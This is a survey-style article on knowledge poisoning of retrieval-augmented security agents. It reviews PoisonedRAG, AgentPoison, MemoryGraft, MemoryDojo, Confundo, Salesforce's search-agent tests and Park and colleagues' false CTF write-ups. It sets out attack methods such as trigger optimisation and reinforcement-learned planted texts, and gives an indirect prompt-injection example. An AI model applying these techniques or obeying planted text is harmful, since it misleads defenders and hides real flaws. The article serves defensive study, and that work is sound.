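# Knowledge poisoning of retrieval-augmented security agents

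## What a retrieval-augmented security agent is and how its documents can mislead it

Knowledge poisoning means placing false or malicious content where an AI system will later look it up. A security agent is an AI system that uses tools to investigate, attack or defend computer systems. It is built around a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to generate more text. Developers connect the model to software that can search logs, run commands or disconnect a machine from the network. The model's training stops at some date and covers little of any one organisation's private information, so many agents also look up documents relevant to the task and add them to the model's input. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and the collection of documents is the agent's knowledge base. Anyone who can change the knowledge base may be able to change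 what the agent does without altering the model or the agent's software.

### The work of a security agent

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's systems and responds to attacks. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper proposing a group of cooperating agents, reports that monitoring software often sends a SOC tens of thousands of alerts a day. The estimates it cites for the share of false alarms range from 40–45% in industry reports to almost 99% in academic work, so even the lowest would mean thousands of pointless investigations a day.

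Triage is the first sorting of these alerts. The triage agent in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) filters them and adds context: the importance of the affected machine and any relevant threat intelligence (reports and data about attackers, their methods and their infrastructure). It then escalates or closes each alert. In a trial on six synthetic alerts, the agent caught every real threat, while a fixed set of rules caught three quarters of them, but six alerts are too few to establish an advantage. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) uses a harder test, in which the agent starts from a single alert and has to search for supporting evidence in telemetry (the logs, measurements and traces that systems record about their own operation).

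Other agents analyse vulnerabilities, which are flaws that could let someone defeat a security control. An exploit is a method or program that uses such a flaw. Publicly known flaws receive a number in a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and practitioners call the flaw itself "a CVE". A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the vendor has a fix ready. Researchers often test these agents on capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which the solver attacks a deliberately weak program or website and proves success by recovering a hidden piece of text, the flag.

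The third job, incident response, begins during or after an attack. Its most urgent part is containment, which means stopping the attack from spreading, for example by isolating a machine or blocking a domain. Language models are appealing here because they can propose responses to situations nobody wrote a rule for, but they also invent wrong actions that sound right. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) describes a system that addresses this partly with RAG, which ties the model's proposals to current threat information and knowledge of the system under attack. This removes some of the model's own errors, but errors in the retrieved documents can now mislead it.

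### Two things called a playbook

In a SOC, a playbook is a response procedure. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards institute NIST, describes playbooks as actionable steps for people to perform in particular situations. It cites as an example the *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021) from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which guide federal agencies from declaring an incident through containment to recovery and include a checklist.

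Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, use "playbook" differently, to mean a public write-up of how to exploit a particular flaw or solve a particular CTF challenge. Like a response procedure, such a write-up describes how to carry out a security task, and an agent may turn either into commands. But a response procedure normally has an owner inside the organisation and some record of who edited it, while a write-up may come from a stranger with a week-old account. A bad procedure makes a defender do the wrong thing to its own machines, whereas a bad write-up typically makes a vulnerability-hunting agent pursue an approach that doesn't work or leads it to conclude that a real flaw is harmless.

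### From a document to an action

A hypothetical company's SOC keeps a procedure for infected workstations on its internal wiki. Responders disconnect the machine from the network, copy its memory, copy its disk, and then restart it for cleaning. An alert reports malware running on a computer in the accounts department, and an agent must respond.

Most of the processing happens before the alert arrives. In the ingestion stage, software collects the wiki pages and any other documents the company has chosen, then splits them into passages. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes a trade-off in passage length, because long passages blur the main point and short ones break up the meaning. Next, an embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings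 have vectors close together. The vectors are stored in a database.

When the alert comes in, the agent forms a query, perhaps "response procedure for malware on a workstation", and the same embedding model converts that into a vector as well. The retriever, the component that does the searching, compares the query with every passage. In the notation of Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, the knowledge base is a set of documents D = {d₁, …, dₙ}, and the retriever R takes a query q and returns the k most similar ones:

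R(q, D) = D_q, the k documents d in D with the highest sim(E(q), E(d)).

Here E is the embedding and sim a measure of closeness. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Suppose the workstation procedure scores 0.83, a note on the company's laptop models 0.71 and a page about phishing emails 0.64. With k = 2, the agent gets the procedure and the laptop note. This basic rule does not account for whether a passage is true or who wrote it. Many systems add a second model that re-orders the best candidates, or combine the vector search with an ordinary keyword search. Park and colleagues' test agent combines the two searches over 8,651 security write-ups, and Microsoft supports the same combination for its assistant Security Copilot.

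The system now joins the query and the passages into one augmented input, q′ = (q, D_q), and the model G produces an output y = G(q′). In a question-answering system, y is an answer that someone can read and doubt. In an agent, y may be a tool call, such as a command to disconnect a machine. The tool's result goes back into the model's input before the agent takes the next step, and this repeats throughout the procedure. An early mistake therefore changes the conditions for later steps.

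### A definition of poisoning

Arzanipour and colleagues define poisoning in the same notation. An attacker adds a set of crafted documents D_poi to the knowledge base, which becomes

D′ = D ∪ D_poi.

For a query q* that the attacker has in mind, the attack succeeds if at least one crafted document turns up among the results:

R(q*, D′) ∩ D_poi ≠ ∅.

This definition is precise, but it is too narrow for security agents because it covers only added documents. An attacker can also change a line in an existing page d, producing d′, without changing the number of documents: D′ = (D \ {d}) ∪ {d′}. The definition is also too loose, because it counts the attack as a success as soon as the retriever finds the document, even if the model then ignores it. Mu and colleagues require the planted text to reach the top k (the retrieval condition), and also to override what the model learned in training and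 bring about the output the attacker wants (the generation condition). PoisonedRAG, an early attack on question-answering systems, aimed to meet both conditions.

For an agent, the action is what matters, so poisoning succeeds in the full sense when the agent, given the same task, acts differently with D′ than it would have with D because of the planted content. A model can give different outputs on the same input, so an experimenter has to compare how often each action occurs over many runs with D and with D′. Success rates from different experiments are directly comparable only if the experimenters counted the same thing, whether that was documents found, answers changed or actions taken.

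### One altered step

Now someone edits the company's procedure so that the restart comes before the memory copy. The page has the same words in a slightly different order, so its vector hardly changes. For the same query, it will again score close to 0.83 and rank first. Editing an existing page this way avoids the work of making a new document rank well.

The agent disconnects the machine, restarts it and then copies its memory. The copy succeeds but is worthless, because the restart has cleared what the malware left there. In *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, Brezinski and Killalea (2002) advise collecting the most short-lived evidence first, and their example list puts memory and the table of running processes well before the disk. They also warn against shutting a machine down before collection is complete, partly because an attacker may have altered the startup or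 shutdown scripts to destroy evidence. If the malware existed only in memory, a copy of the disk will not make up for the loss, and the investigators may never learn how the attacker got in or which other machines are affected.

A capable model might detect the altered step, because the rule about memory is old and public and was very likely in its training data. But the step could also pass as legitimate. CISA's *I've Been Hit By Ransomware!*, a checklist for victims, tells responders to power a device down if they can't disconnect it from the network, and adds that doing so sacrifices the evidence in memory. A company could also have its own reasons for restarting early. An agent that overrode its employer's procedures whenever they differed from standard guidance would be a poor agent, and the developers probably built it to follow them.

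The result is the same whether an intruder edited the page to destroy evidence or an administrator accidentally pasted two lines in the wrong order. The output G(q, D_q) is a function of the query and the text, which are identical in both cases, so the retrieval and the restart are identical too. An unedited page can also mislead the agent. If the splitting stage cuts the page between the memory copy and the restart, and the retriever returns only the second half, the agent receives a procedure without the memory copy.

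Intent does matter for other reasons. An attacker, unlike someone who makes a mistake, can choose the step that does the most damage, time the edit, and make another one after somebody repairs the first. Provenance, the record of where a document came from and who changed it, can help to find the culprit and undo the change, but it won't show that an honest administrator's edit was wrong. Checking the content catches both malicious changes and honest mistakes. NIST suggests testing procedures periodically to verify their accuracy, and a single rehearsal on a spare machine would have exposed the altered order. Brezinski and Killalea also want procedures to be tested, and to be unambiguous and leave as few decisions as possible to be made on the spot. That is sound advice for collecting evidence under pressure, but it also gives the person or agent following a procedure little chance to notice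 when it is wrong.

### False claims and hidden instructions

Harmful content in a document can be a hidden instruction or a false claim. Indirect prompt injection hides instructions in material that a model reads as data. For example, a web page might contain a line telling any AI system that processes it to disregard its task and send a file somewhere. The attack works because a model receives instructions and data in one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. A false claim misstates a fact without telling the model what to do. For example, a document might say that a certain software library checks its input before using it, so a reported flaw cannot be reached. An agent that accepts this claim concludes for itself that the flaw is not exploitable and stops investigating.

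In their survey, Mu and colleagues distinguish data poisoning from "indirect attacks", which use outside data to carry an injected prompt. Park and colleagues planted write-ups based on false claims. They describe their attack as corrupting the evidence while leaving the prompt unchanged.

This distinction determines which defences can work. An injection filter looks for text that reads as an order to the model, such as a demand to ignore earlier instructions or call a tool. The sentence about the software library contains no such order. It is a plain statement in the same style as the true sentences around it, and it does not need to be hidden from human readers, who may well believe it too. It is false because the library behaves differently, and a filter cannot check that behaviour by inspecting the document. Park and colleagues' Verification Boundary, a three-level classification of claims,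 addresses whether the agent has other evidence against such a claim.

Playbooks are harder to filter because their legitimate steps are commands, just like the altered restart step. A filter that removes commands would empty the SOC's procedures, while one that allows them has no basis for blocking the altered step, which calls for an ordinary action on the right machine at the wrong time. Like the claim about the library, the altered step passes the filter because its error is factual.

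### Who can write to an agent's sources

How exposed an agent is depends a good deal on who can supply the text it reads, and this varies widely among the main entry points.

| Entry point | What the agent takes from it | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Public write-ups | Exploit methods, early accounts of new flaws | Anyone with an account on a code-hosting site, blog or forum |
| Threat feeds | Hostile addresses and domains, reports on attackers | The publisher and, on shared feeds, the contributing organisations |
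| Internal wikis | Response procedures, policies, past cases | Staff with editing rights, or an intruder using a staff account |
| Agent memory | Facts that users asked it to keep, records of earlier tasks | Users, and the agent itself |
| Telemetry | Logs and other traces of activity | Anyone whose activity the systems record, including the attacker |

For public write-ups, Park and colleagues assume only that the attacker can publish. The attacker needs no access to the agent, its memory or the system it is working on. They note that earlier researchers had already found fake and malicious exploit code in public repositories. The danger is greatest just after a flaw becomes known, when amateurs have posted about it but the vendor has not.

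Threat feeds have fewer authors and more immediate effects. CISA advises agencies to collect feeds from government, trusted partners, commercial firms and open sources, load them into the SOC's central log system, and block known malicious behaviour. It also urges agencies to share the indicators they find, so organisations that read a shared feed often contribute to it.

An internal wiki is usually safer, but not once an attacker is inside the network, which is when the SOC needs it. CISA recommends running SOC systems separately from the rest of the organisation's IT for this sort of reason, and a procedure on the general company wiki lacks that protection. An "internal" knowledge base can also contain external documents. According to Microsoft's *Describe knowledge base connections*, the one behind Security Copilot might include wikis, response procedures, historical data or even information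 from public repositories. Once these documents share an index, the retriever ranks them all by the same similarity score, regardless of their source.

Memory is the newest of these entry points. Elastic's *AI Assistant Knowledge Base* let users of a security assistant store a fact permanently by telling it to "Always remember" it. These entries were private to the user by default, which limited the damage each could do, and Elastic has since deprecated the assistant. In *STAIR* (2026), an incident-response agent retrieves stored experience, good and bad, from earlier responses. Its developers compiled the store in advance and kept it fixed during testing. If the agent kept adding to the store during use, it could record a response based on a false document and later retrieve it as experience.

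Attackers can insert text into telemetry through the attack itself. The log of a failed login can contain whatever user name the attacker typed, and a web server's log commonly records the user-agent string, which the client can set to any text. Logs are often stored outside the knowledge base, and the agent reads them through a search tool, but their text ends up in the same model input as everything else. The attacker doesn't need to publish anything, have editing rights or steal a password, and a triage agent can't ignore the logs because its job is to read them.

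## Early attacks with planted documents and planted memories

Researchers first studied knowledge poisoning on systems that answer factual questions, where success is easy to define: the system gives the wrong answer the attacker chose. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024; presented at USENIX Security 2025) introduced the attack that much of the later work builds on or uses for comparison. Research on the topic grew quickly, and data poisoning was the largest category in Mu and colleagues' 2026 survey of RAG security, with 28.4% of the literature. Other researchers soon extended the idea from documents to the memories that agents keep of earlier tasks.

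### Two conditions for a planted answer

In PoisonedRAG, the attacker can add a few texts to the knowledge base but can't read the texts already there or query the model. The black-box version also denies the attacker any knowledge of the retriever. In the white-box version the attacker has the retriever's parameters, which is realistic when a company uses a publicly available one. For M questions qᵢ, each with a wrong answer aᵢ, the attacker looks for the set of planted texts D_poi that maximises

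(1/M) · Σᵢ 1[ G(qᵢ, R(qᵢ, D ∪ D_poi)) = aᵢ ].

As before, R is the retriever and G is the model. The term 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the whole expression is the share of questions on which the attack works.

An attacker without access to the model can't optimise this directly, so Zou and colleagues treat the retrieval condition and the generation condition as separate problems. The two can conflict. A text that only copies the question ranks very high but contains no answer. On the Natural Questions dataset, such copies filled all five places in the results but produced the wrong answer only 3% of the time. Short false passages without the question often misled the model when retrieved, but they filled only about half the places, and the attack succeeded on 69% of questions.

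PoisonedRAG joins two kinds of text, one that resembles the question and one that states the wrong answer as fact in about 30 words. GPT-4 wrote the second part, and the attacker tested it by giving it to a model as the only context. If the model didn't produce the wrong answer, the attacker asked GPT-4 for a new version. This took fewer than three attempts on average.

In the main test, Zou and colleagues used 100 questions from each of three datasets and planted five texts per question. The retriever returned five texts to PaLM 2, a Google model. The third column of the table gives the black-box results. The remaining columns come from a separate test in which they fixed how many of the five retrieved texts were planted.

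| Dataset | Clean texts | Success in main test | 1 of 5 planted | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 97% | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 99% | 54% | 64% | 78% | 88% | 100% |
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 91% | 44% | 65% | 84% | 93% | 99% |

The five planted texts sit among millions, but the model reads only five retrieved texts, and in the main test 89% to 100% of those were planted. The attack therefore achieved its high success rates when the model had almost nothing true to read on the subject. With a single planted text, the attack worked about half the time, which is more informative about subjects where true texts compete with planted ones. Even that rate may slightly overstate the attack's strength, because the clean texts didn't always contain the answer. Without any attack, the system answered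 only 70% to 83% of the questions correctly.

Retrieving more texts reduces the share that are planted but does not stop the attack. When the system retrieved 50 texts, about a tenth of them planted, the attack still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions. Planted texts were retrieved for only 0.3% of 1,000 unrelated questions and changed none of the answers, so an owner who tests the system on ordinary questions would probably not notice the attack.

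Zou and colleagues scored the attacks slightly generously, counting a success whenever the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the output. They even counted a case in which GPT-4 said the false claim was true "in an alternate universe" and then gave the correct answer. When they checked the Natural Questions outputs by hand, the success rate fell from 97% to 92% for GPT-4 and rose from 97% to 98% for PaLM 2.

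The researchers also attacked an agent that used ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between reasoning and actions. The agent could either search the knowledge base or finish with an answer. The attack's success rate fell to 72%, 58% and 52% on the three datasets, probably because the agent writes its own search phrases, while the planted texts match the wording of the original question. The agent can also search several times and collect more clean text. Security agents work in much the same way, so these lower rates are a better starting point for estimating their vulnerability than the headline rates.

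Later attacks needed fewer texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per question, and Chang, Li and colleagues also poison a single document in *One Shot Dominance*. Using fewer texts helps an attacker who plants public write-ups, because five new pages making the same odd claim would look more suspicious than one.

### Memories that a trigger retrieves

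Many agents store records of earlier tasks and their solutions. When a new task arrives, the agent retrieves similar records and the model uses them as worked examples. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) planted harmful examples in such stores and tied them to a trigger, a short string the attacker chooses. When a request contains the trigger, the agent retrieves the harmful examples. For other requests it retrieves normal ones, and its accuracy on those requests fell by only 0.74% on average.

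The method relies on the geometry of the embedding. Chen and colleagues search for a trigger t that minimises

L_uni(t) + λ · L_cpt(t).

The uniqueness term L_uni is the negative of the average distance from requests containing the trigger to the centres of clusters of ordinary records. Minimising it pushes these requests far from the ordinary records. The compactness term L_cpt is the average distance of the same requests from their own mean, so minimising it pulls them together. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. The planted records also contain the trigger, so they end up in the same otherwise empty region and are the nearest neighbours of any request that includes it. Two constraints require the trigger to cause the harmful action and to read naturally in the request. When Chen and colleagues left out the uniqueness term, the retrieval rate fell from 80.0% to 57.4%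 for a driving agent and from 65.5% to 25.5% for a question-answering agent.

Chen and colleagues attacked three agents. The driving agent had about 23,000 stored experiences, and they added 20 to trigger a target action, such as a sudden stop. The question-answering agent had 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and they added four. The third agent managed health records, and the attack aimed to make it delete patient information. This agent started with only four experiences, and nearly every attack worked on so small a store, so they enlarged it to 700 before planting two. A newly installed agent with little in its memory may be especially easy to poison.

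The paper's abstract reports an average success rate above 80% with less than 0.1% of the records poisoned. That success rate matches the retrieval results, where all the retrieved examples were planted ones in 81.2% of tests. In those tests, the agent generated the target action 59.4% of the time. The final harmful effect, such as a collision, occurred in 62.6% of all tests. The share of poisoned records was higher than the abstract reports for the health-record agent, at two in 700, or almost 0.3%.

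Even the 62.6% average is a doubtful estimate of the harm the planted examples caused. In one configuration of the health-record agent, using Llama 3, retrieval succeeded in 96.7% of tests, and the target action followed in 7.7% of those. At most about 11% of all tests can have included the target action, even if it occurred every time retrieval failed. Yet Chen and colleagues recorded the final effect in 68.9% of tests, so their measure must have counted outcomes that the agent reached in some other way.

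The main practical obstacle is getting the trigger into the agent's request. An attacker can rarely control what a doctor types into a health-record system. A triage agent may be more exposed, because it can build its search query from alert text, which may include logged values the attacker chose. Chen and colleagues didn't test this route. They also gave the attacker access to the embedding model's parameters for tuning the trigger, although the resulting triggers often worked with other embedding models.

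### False records of past success

*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) describes an attack that needs no trigger. The attacker plants records that look like reports of tasks the agent completed successfully, and writes them to resemble common requests. An agent looking for help with an ordinary task may then find a bad example and imitate it. This is close to poisoning a playbook, since each record describes how to do a job.

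The attack targets DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent from the MetaGPT framework, running on GPT-4o. The attacker supplies a document that looks like ordinary project notes and contains code. The agent reads the document and runs the code, which builds a memory store of 110 records. One hundred are harmless, and the other ten recommend unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping validation or sending data to an outside server, as validated and safe. The store remains on disk and affects later sessions until somebody clears it.

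Srivastava and He then ran 12 ordinary queries. For each, the agent combined the top three records from a keyword search with the top three from a vector search, so a planted record could be retrieved through either one. Of the 48 records retrieved, 23 (47.9%) were planted. Picking 48 at random from the store would have produced about four planted records.

That result covers retrieval only. Srivastava and He conclude that the agent adopts the unsafe shortcuts, but they did not measure how often. They wrote the planted records and the 12 test queries by hand, and they acknowledge that the seeds were few and that the attacker knew which files the agent would read. A bigger problem is that the attack relies on the agent running code from a stranger's document, which already lets the attacker act directly, without waiting for a false memory to have an effect. Planting memories would still appeal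 to an attacker who wanted the damage to last and to look like the agent's own bad habit.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured the later behaviour that MemoryGraft left out. They joined tasks into 155 sequences across office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack, with each task in a separate session. The attacker's text appeared in the result of only one tool call and could affect later sessions only through memory. They counted how often the agent carried out the attacker's objective in those later sessions. All five memory systems they tested were susceptible, though to very different degrees. Tuning the text to the particular memory system raised success by roughly 2% to 31%.

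MemoryDojo also traced how planted content spreads. Sometimes the original record stays in memory and the agent retrieves it again. In other cases the agent acts on the record and saves an account of what it did, which creates a second poisoned record. Deleting the original would leave the second one in place, so a team cleaning up after an attack also has to search the agent's later memories. MemoryDojo's planted texts are instructions, however, which makes them a form of indirect prompt injection. The results don't show whether a false example or a false claim would spread as easily.

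### Planted text that survives document processing

The early attacks on question-answering systems had a weakness that tests tended to miss, because the tests often used short documents, which the software stored whole. When a real system splits a long document, a boundary may fall in the middle of the planted text. One half might then match the question but lack the wrong answer, while the half with the answer no longer matches. Real users also phrase the same question in different ways. In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that these conditions made existing attacks much less effective, and they trained a model to write planted texts that work despite them.

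The training needs no examples of good planted texts. A small model with 0.6 billion parameters writes a text p for a question q and a wrong answer a, and then receives a score:

score(p) = R_ret + R_gen + R_lex + R_ppl.

R_ret measures how closely the text matches the question, both in its words and in its embedding. R_gen is 1 if a stand-in model gives the wrong answer after reading the text, and 0 otherwise. R_lex repeats both checks for reworded versions of the question, and R_ppl rewards fluent language. To prepare for the text being split, the training program cuts it at a random point, scores each piece and keeps the higher score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model that writes the texts to increase their scores, and over time it learns to produce texts in which at least one piece still works after a cut.

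Hu and colleagues tested their attack, Confundo, on a system that splits documents into passages of 128 tokens (words or parts of words) and retrieves three of them. The attacker couldn't query the system and knew nothing about its configuration. On questions about the Harry Potter books, with Llama 3 as the answering model, one planted text of about 30 words succeeded 88% of the time. The next best method, the single-document attack by Chang and colleagues, succeeded 54% of the time with texts nearly four times as long. Rewording the questions reduced Confundo's success by only 7%, while the other attacks lost a further 40–50%.

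When the training left out preparation for splitting and rewording, success fell from 88% to 59%, even though the retriever still found the planted text 91% of the time. When it left out the reward for producing the wrong answer, success fell to 6%. The attack is easy to repeat because the trained model can write texts for new questions. A version trained on Harry Potter succeeded on 78% of questions about news articles that it had never seen. *Cordon-MAS* (2026), a later proposal for defending RAG systems, identifies the planted text's ability to survive processing as Confundo's key threat.

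Hu and colleagues suggest that website owners could also use Confundo to hide false text in their pages, where human visitors wouldn't see it, to spoil the answers of companies that copy the content without permission. On a made-up academic's homepage, a RAG system could correctly answer 40 questions before the text was added and only two afterwards. If site owners adopted this, an agent that collects public pages could pick up false claims from people who never meant to attack it.

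### False documents in front of search agents

Confundo's tests still used systems that retrieve once and answer. Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* describes an experiment with agents that choose their own searches and decide when to stop. The experiment used 641 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark whose questions usually take several searches to answer. Salesforce planted wrong answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 models had given to the same questions, which kept them believable. The agents ran on two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B.

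In the most artificial setting, Salesforce inserted a false document directly into the results of one of the agent's first five searches. The agent then gave the planted answer about 80% of the time, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. It made little difference which of the five searches returned the document.

In the next setting, the agent had to find the planted document itself. Salesforce mixed one false document per question into a collection of more than 100,000 clean ones. Each false document satisfied every requirement in its question. The larger model now gave the planted answer 22.9% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 21.9% to 9.0%. In the last setting, Salesforce broke each question into three facts and wrote a less specific false document about each, to imitate an attacker who knows the subject but not the exact question. The attack succeeded 18.5% of the time with the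 larger model. This simulated attacker still had an advantage over a real one, because the three facts came from the question itself.

The fall from 80% to 22.9% allows a rough estimate of how often the agent came across the false document. If reading it leads to the planted answer 80% of the time, and not reading it never does, then

P(reading it) ≈ 0.229 / 0.80 ≈ 0.29.

On these assumptions, the agent read the document for fewer than a third of the questions, and when the attack failed, it was usually because the agent had not retrieved the document. The estimate is probably a little high, since the planted answers were mistakes that models had made without poisoning, and the agent could sometimes have made them anyway. The 12.9-percentage-point drop in accuracy is a more cautious measure of the damage.

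The agents' behaviour after reading a false document is more worrying than the success rate. They searched less and reported more confidence. They began to seek support for the planted answer instead of alternatives to it, and often gave that answer even when they found no support. An operator who used the agents' stated confidence to choose which answers to review would have reviewed the wrong ones.

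### What remains unknown about security agents

None of these experiments tested an agent doing security work, and the attacks could work better or worse against one. It may be easier to get a planted document retrieved. A query about a known flaw usually contains its CVE number, so a false write-up that includes the number will match a keyword search exactly, and soon after disclosure there may be few other documents about the flaw. Queries about an alert on a private network are harder for an attacker to predict.

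The results for PaLM 2 and GPT-4o may not hold for current models, which are far more capable and may be better at spotting contradictions between sources. Confundo gives limited support for that possibility, because its attack succeeded 86% to 92% of the time on all the answering models tested, including the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Better detection of contradictions also would not help when a planted text contradicts nothing else the model has read.

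Most of the experiments measured wrong answers rather than harmful actions. AgentPoison did measure actions, but its attack used a trigger and worked examples rather than false facts. MemoryGraft planted bad procedures but did not count how often the agent followed them. These experiments therefore don't show how often an agent would follow something like the altered workstation procedure.

The biggest gap between these experiments and security work is that a security agent can often check a retrieved text against the thing it describes. In one of their additional tests, Zou and colleagues had a model judge whether the retrieved texts supported or refuted a claim, and the planted texts produced the attacker's chosen verdict 97% of the time. A triage agent makes a similar judgement when it decides whether an alert is real, but the model in that test had only the texts. If a write-up states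 that a library checks its input, a security agent can read the library's code or send it bad input on a test machine. If a report describes an internet address as harmless, the agent can search the telemetry for connections to it.

An agent with the tools to check a claim may not use them. Salesforce's agents were free to keep searching but searched less. Some claims also can't be checked, for example when the code is private or the relevant logs no longer exist. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how often an agent with access to the real system rejects a false document. Park and colleagues' study of false write-ups examines this question for vulnerability-hunting agents.

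## An experiment with false write-ups given to vulnerability-hunting agents

After a capture-the-flag (CTF) competition, participants often publish write-ups of how they solved the challenges. A typical write-up covers the flaw, the tools, the dead ends and the final steps that produced the flag, according to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026). Developers put write-ups in the knowledge bases of agents that look for vulnerabilities. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), an analysis of automated penetration testing (authorized attacks on a system to find its weaknesses), lists them as one of three main types of text in such knowledge bases, along with ready-made attack inputs and general security standards. Write-ups show how one step leads to the next, which helps a model plan a long attack.

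A false write-up can mislead an agent's planning. Park and colleagues tested whether a single false write-up could change an agent's strategy. In their setup, the attacker can only publish the document in advance, so the attacker can't adapt it to what the agent does. But the document stays online and can affect every agent that later retrieves it.

Posting such a document is easy, and a lot of bad material is already online. The security company VulnCheck (2026), which reviews exploit code posted on public code-sharing sites, went through roughly 20,000 exploits in 2025 and nearly 18,000 in under eight months of 2026. After one widely publicised web flaw was disclosed, VulnCheck complained of a staggering volume of fake, broken, malicious and AI-generated code. Much of that code probably came from people seeking attention rather than trying to mislead agents, but it could still mislead an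 agent that retrieved it.

### The agent and its challenges

The test agent merged the rankings from a keyword search and a vector search of its 8,651 write-ups. A planted write-up that names the challenge and describes it accurately should rank high in both searches.

The 11 challenges came from Dreamhack, a Korean training site. Three involved cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a visitor's browser to run the attacker's code. Two involved tricking a server into sending requests on the attacker's behalf, and two involved race conditions, where the outcome depends on the timing of simultaneous operations. The other four concerned a browser security policy, a database query, a page template and a login token. Park and colleagues chose Dreamhack because most of the documentation is in Korean, so a planted English document would have few others to compete with.

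The researchers also picked three training exercises from PortSwigger, whose exercises have many public solutions, as controls. If a false write-up failed to mislead the agent on these, that would suggest that competing information protects the agent. They don't report any results for the exercises, so the evidence for that idea has to come from their separate tests on real CVEs.

Most of the work used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. The researchers then checked selected results on OpenAI's GPT-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro.

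### Three settings and one measure

In the simplest setting, Park and colleagues placed the planted write-up directly in the model's input, along with challenge files such as the source code. They call this "oracle retrieval" because it works as if a perfect retriever had found the document. This setting tests whether the model relies on a false write-up once it has read it.

In the end-to-end setting, the researchers added the planted write-up to a private copy of the knowledge base, and the agent had to search for documents, choose what to use and work on the challenge with its tools. Here the attack could fail because the agent never retrieved the write-up, or because it retrieved it and rejected it. In the third setting, the researchers reran the challenges on a newer model to see whether greater capability changed the outcome.

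Their main measure is the poison adoption rate, the share of cases in which the agent's strategy depends on a claim found only in the planted document. For N cases,

PAR = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[ the strategy in case i depends on a claim found only in the planted document ].

The word "only" excludes mistakes that the model could have picked up elsewhere. A case also doesn't count if the agent repeats the false claim but its plan doesn't depend on it. This makes the measure more relevant to agents than PoisonedRAG's count of wrong answers. It is also harder to apply, because someone has to judge what a strategy depends on. Park and colleagues don't say who made that judgement or whether a second person checked it.

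The central condition in the study is information monopoly, a situation in which the planted document is the only available source on its subject. If D′ₛ is the set of documents about subject s in the poisoned knowledge base, and p is the planted document, then a monopoly means

D′ₛ = {p}.

Retrieving more documents doesn't help the agent, because none of the others is about s. The agent may still have other evidence, such as the challenge's source code or what the model learned in training.

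A monopoly can arise naturally, for example around an obscure challenge or a newly disclosed flaw, but in the end-to-end tests the researchers sometimes created it by withholding correct write-ups. The attacker in their threat model can't do this, because they can only add documents. The results therefore apply to subjects on which the agent's knowledge base has no correct account, and they give little indication of how often that happens. In the Salesforce experiment, where the clean documents stayed in place, the attack succeeded far less often once the agent had to find the planted document itself. A monopoly is also unlikely for famous flaws, because they attract so many posts, although many of those posts may be wrong.

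### Every reported model adopted the false claims

In the cases Park and colleagues report from their comparison of model families, Claude adopted the planted claim on 5 of 5 challenges, GPT-5.3 on 9 of 9 and Gemini on 9 of 9. The researchers sort the effects into three changes in behaviour.

| Change in behaviour | Challenges | Claude | GPT-5.3 | Gemini 3.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed a real flaw | dh-90, dh-106, dh-438, dh-552 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
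| Pursued a path that does not exist | dh-75, dh-434, dh-675 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Used faulty logic on the right flaw | dh-47, dh-435 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

Challenge dh-106 is an example of a dismissed flaw. The write-up misstated how redis-py, a Python library for the Redis data store, handles the expiry of stored data. In such cases, the write-up describes the type of flaw as real but useless to an attacker because of some practical obstacle. The agent accepts this claim and gives up on a flaw it could have exploited. A company that relied on such an agent to check its own software would leave the flaw open.

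In dh-75, the false claim was about how glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, interprets internet addresses written in hexadecimal. The agent still believed the challenge had a weakness, but it pursued an alternative that didn't work.

In dh-47, the agent kept to the right type of flaw but got the method wrong. The false claim was about SQLite's write-ahead log, a file in which the database records changes before merging them into its main file. A wrong account of when those changes become visible, for example, could lead an agent to attack the right place at the wrong time. Such an error may be hard to spot in the agent's report because the diagnosis at the top is correct.

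Claude tended to write longer justifications, GPT-5.3 often produced more concrete attack scripts, and Gemini was more assertive. A long justification may do extra harm if a human reviewer takes it as a sign of careful checking.

The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers studied 11 challenges, but the comparison covers only nine, and they don't explain the other two. They report that models rejected some planted claims even when the write-up was placed directly in the input. If GPT-5.3 and Gemini rejected the claims in both missing challenges, each adopted 9 of 11, or 82%. Claude's score is even less certain because it rests on five cases. The comparison also doesn't specify which Claude generation produced them, which matters because Opus 4.6 rejected some claims that Opus 4 had adopted.

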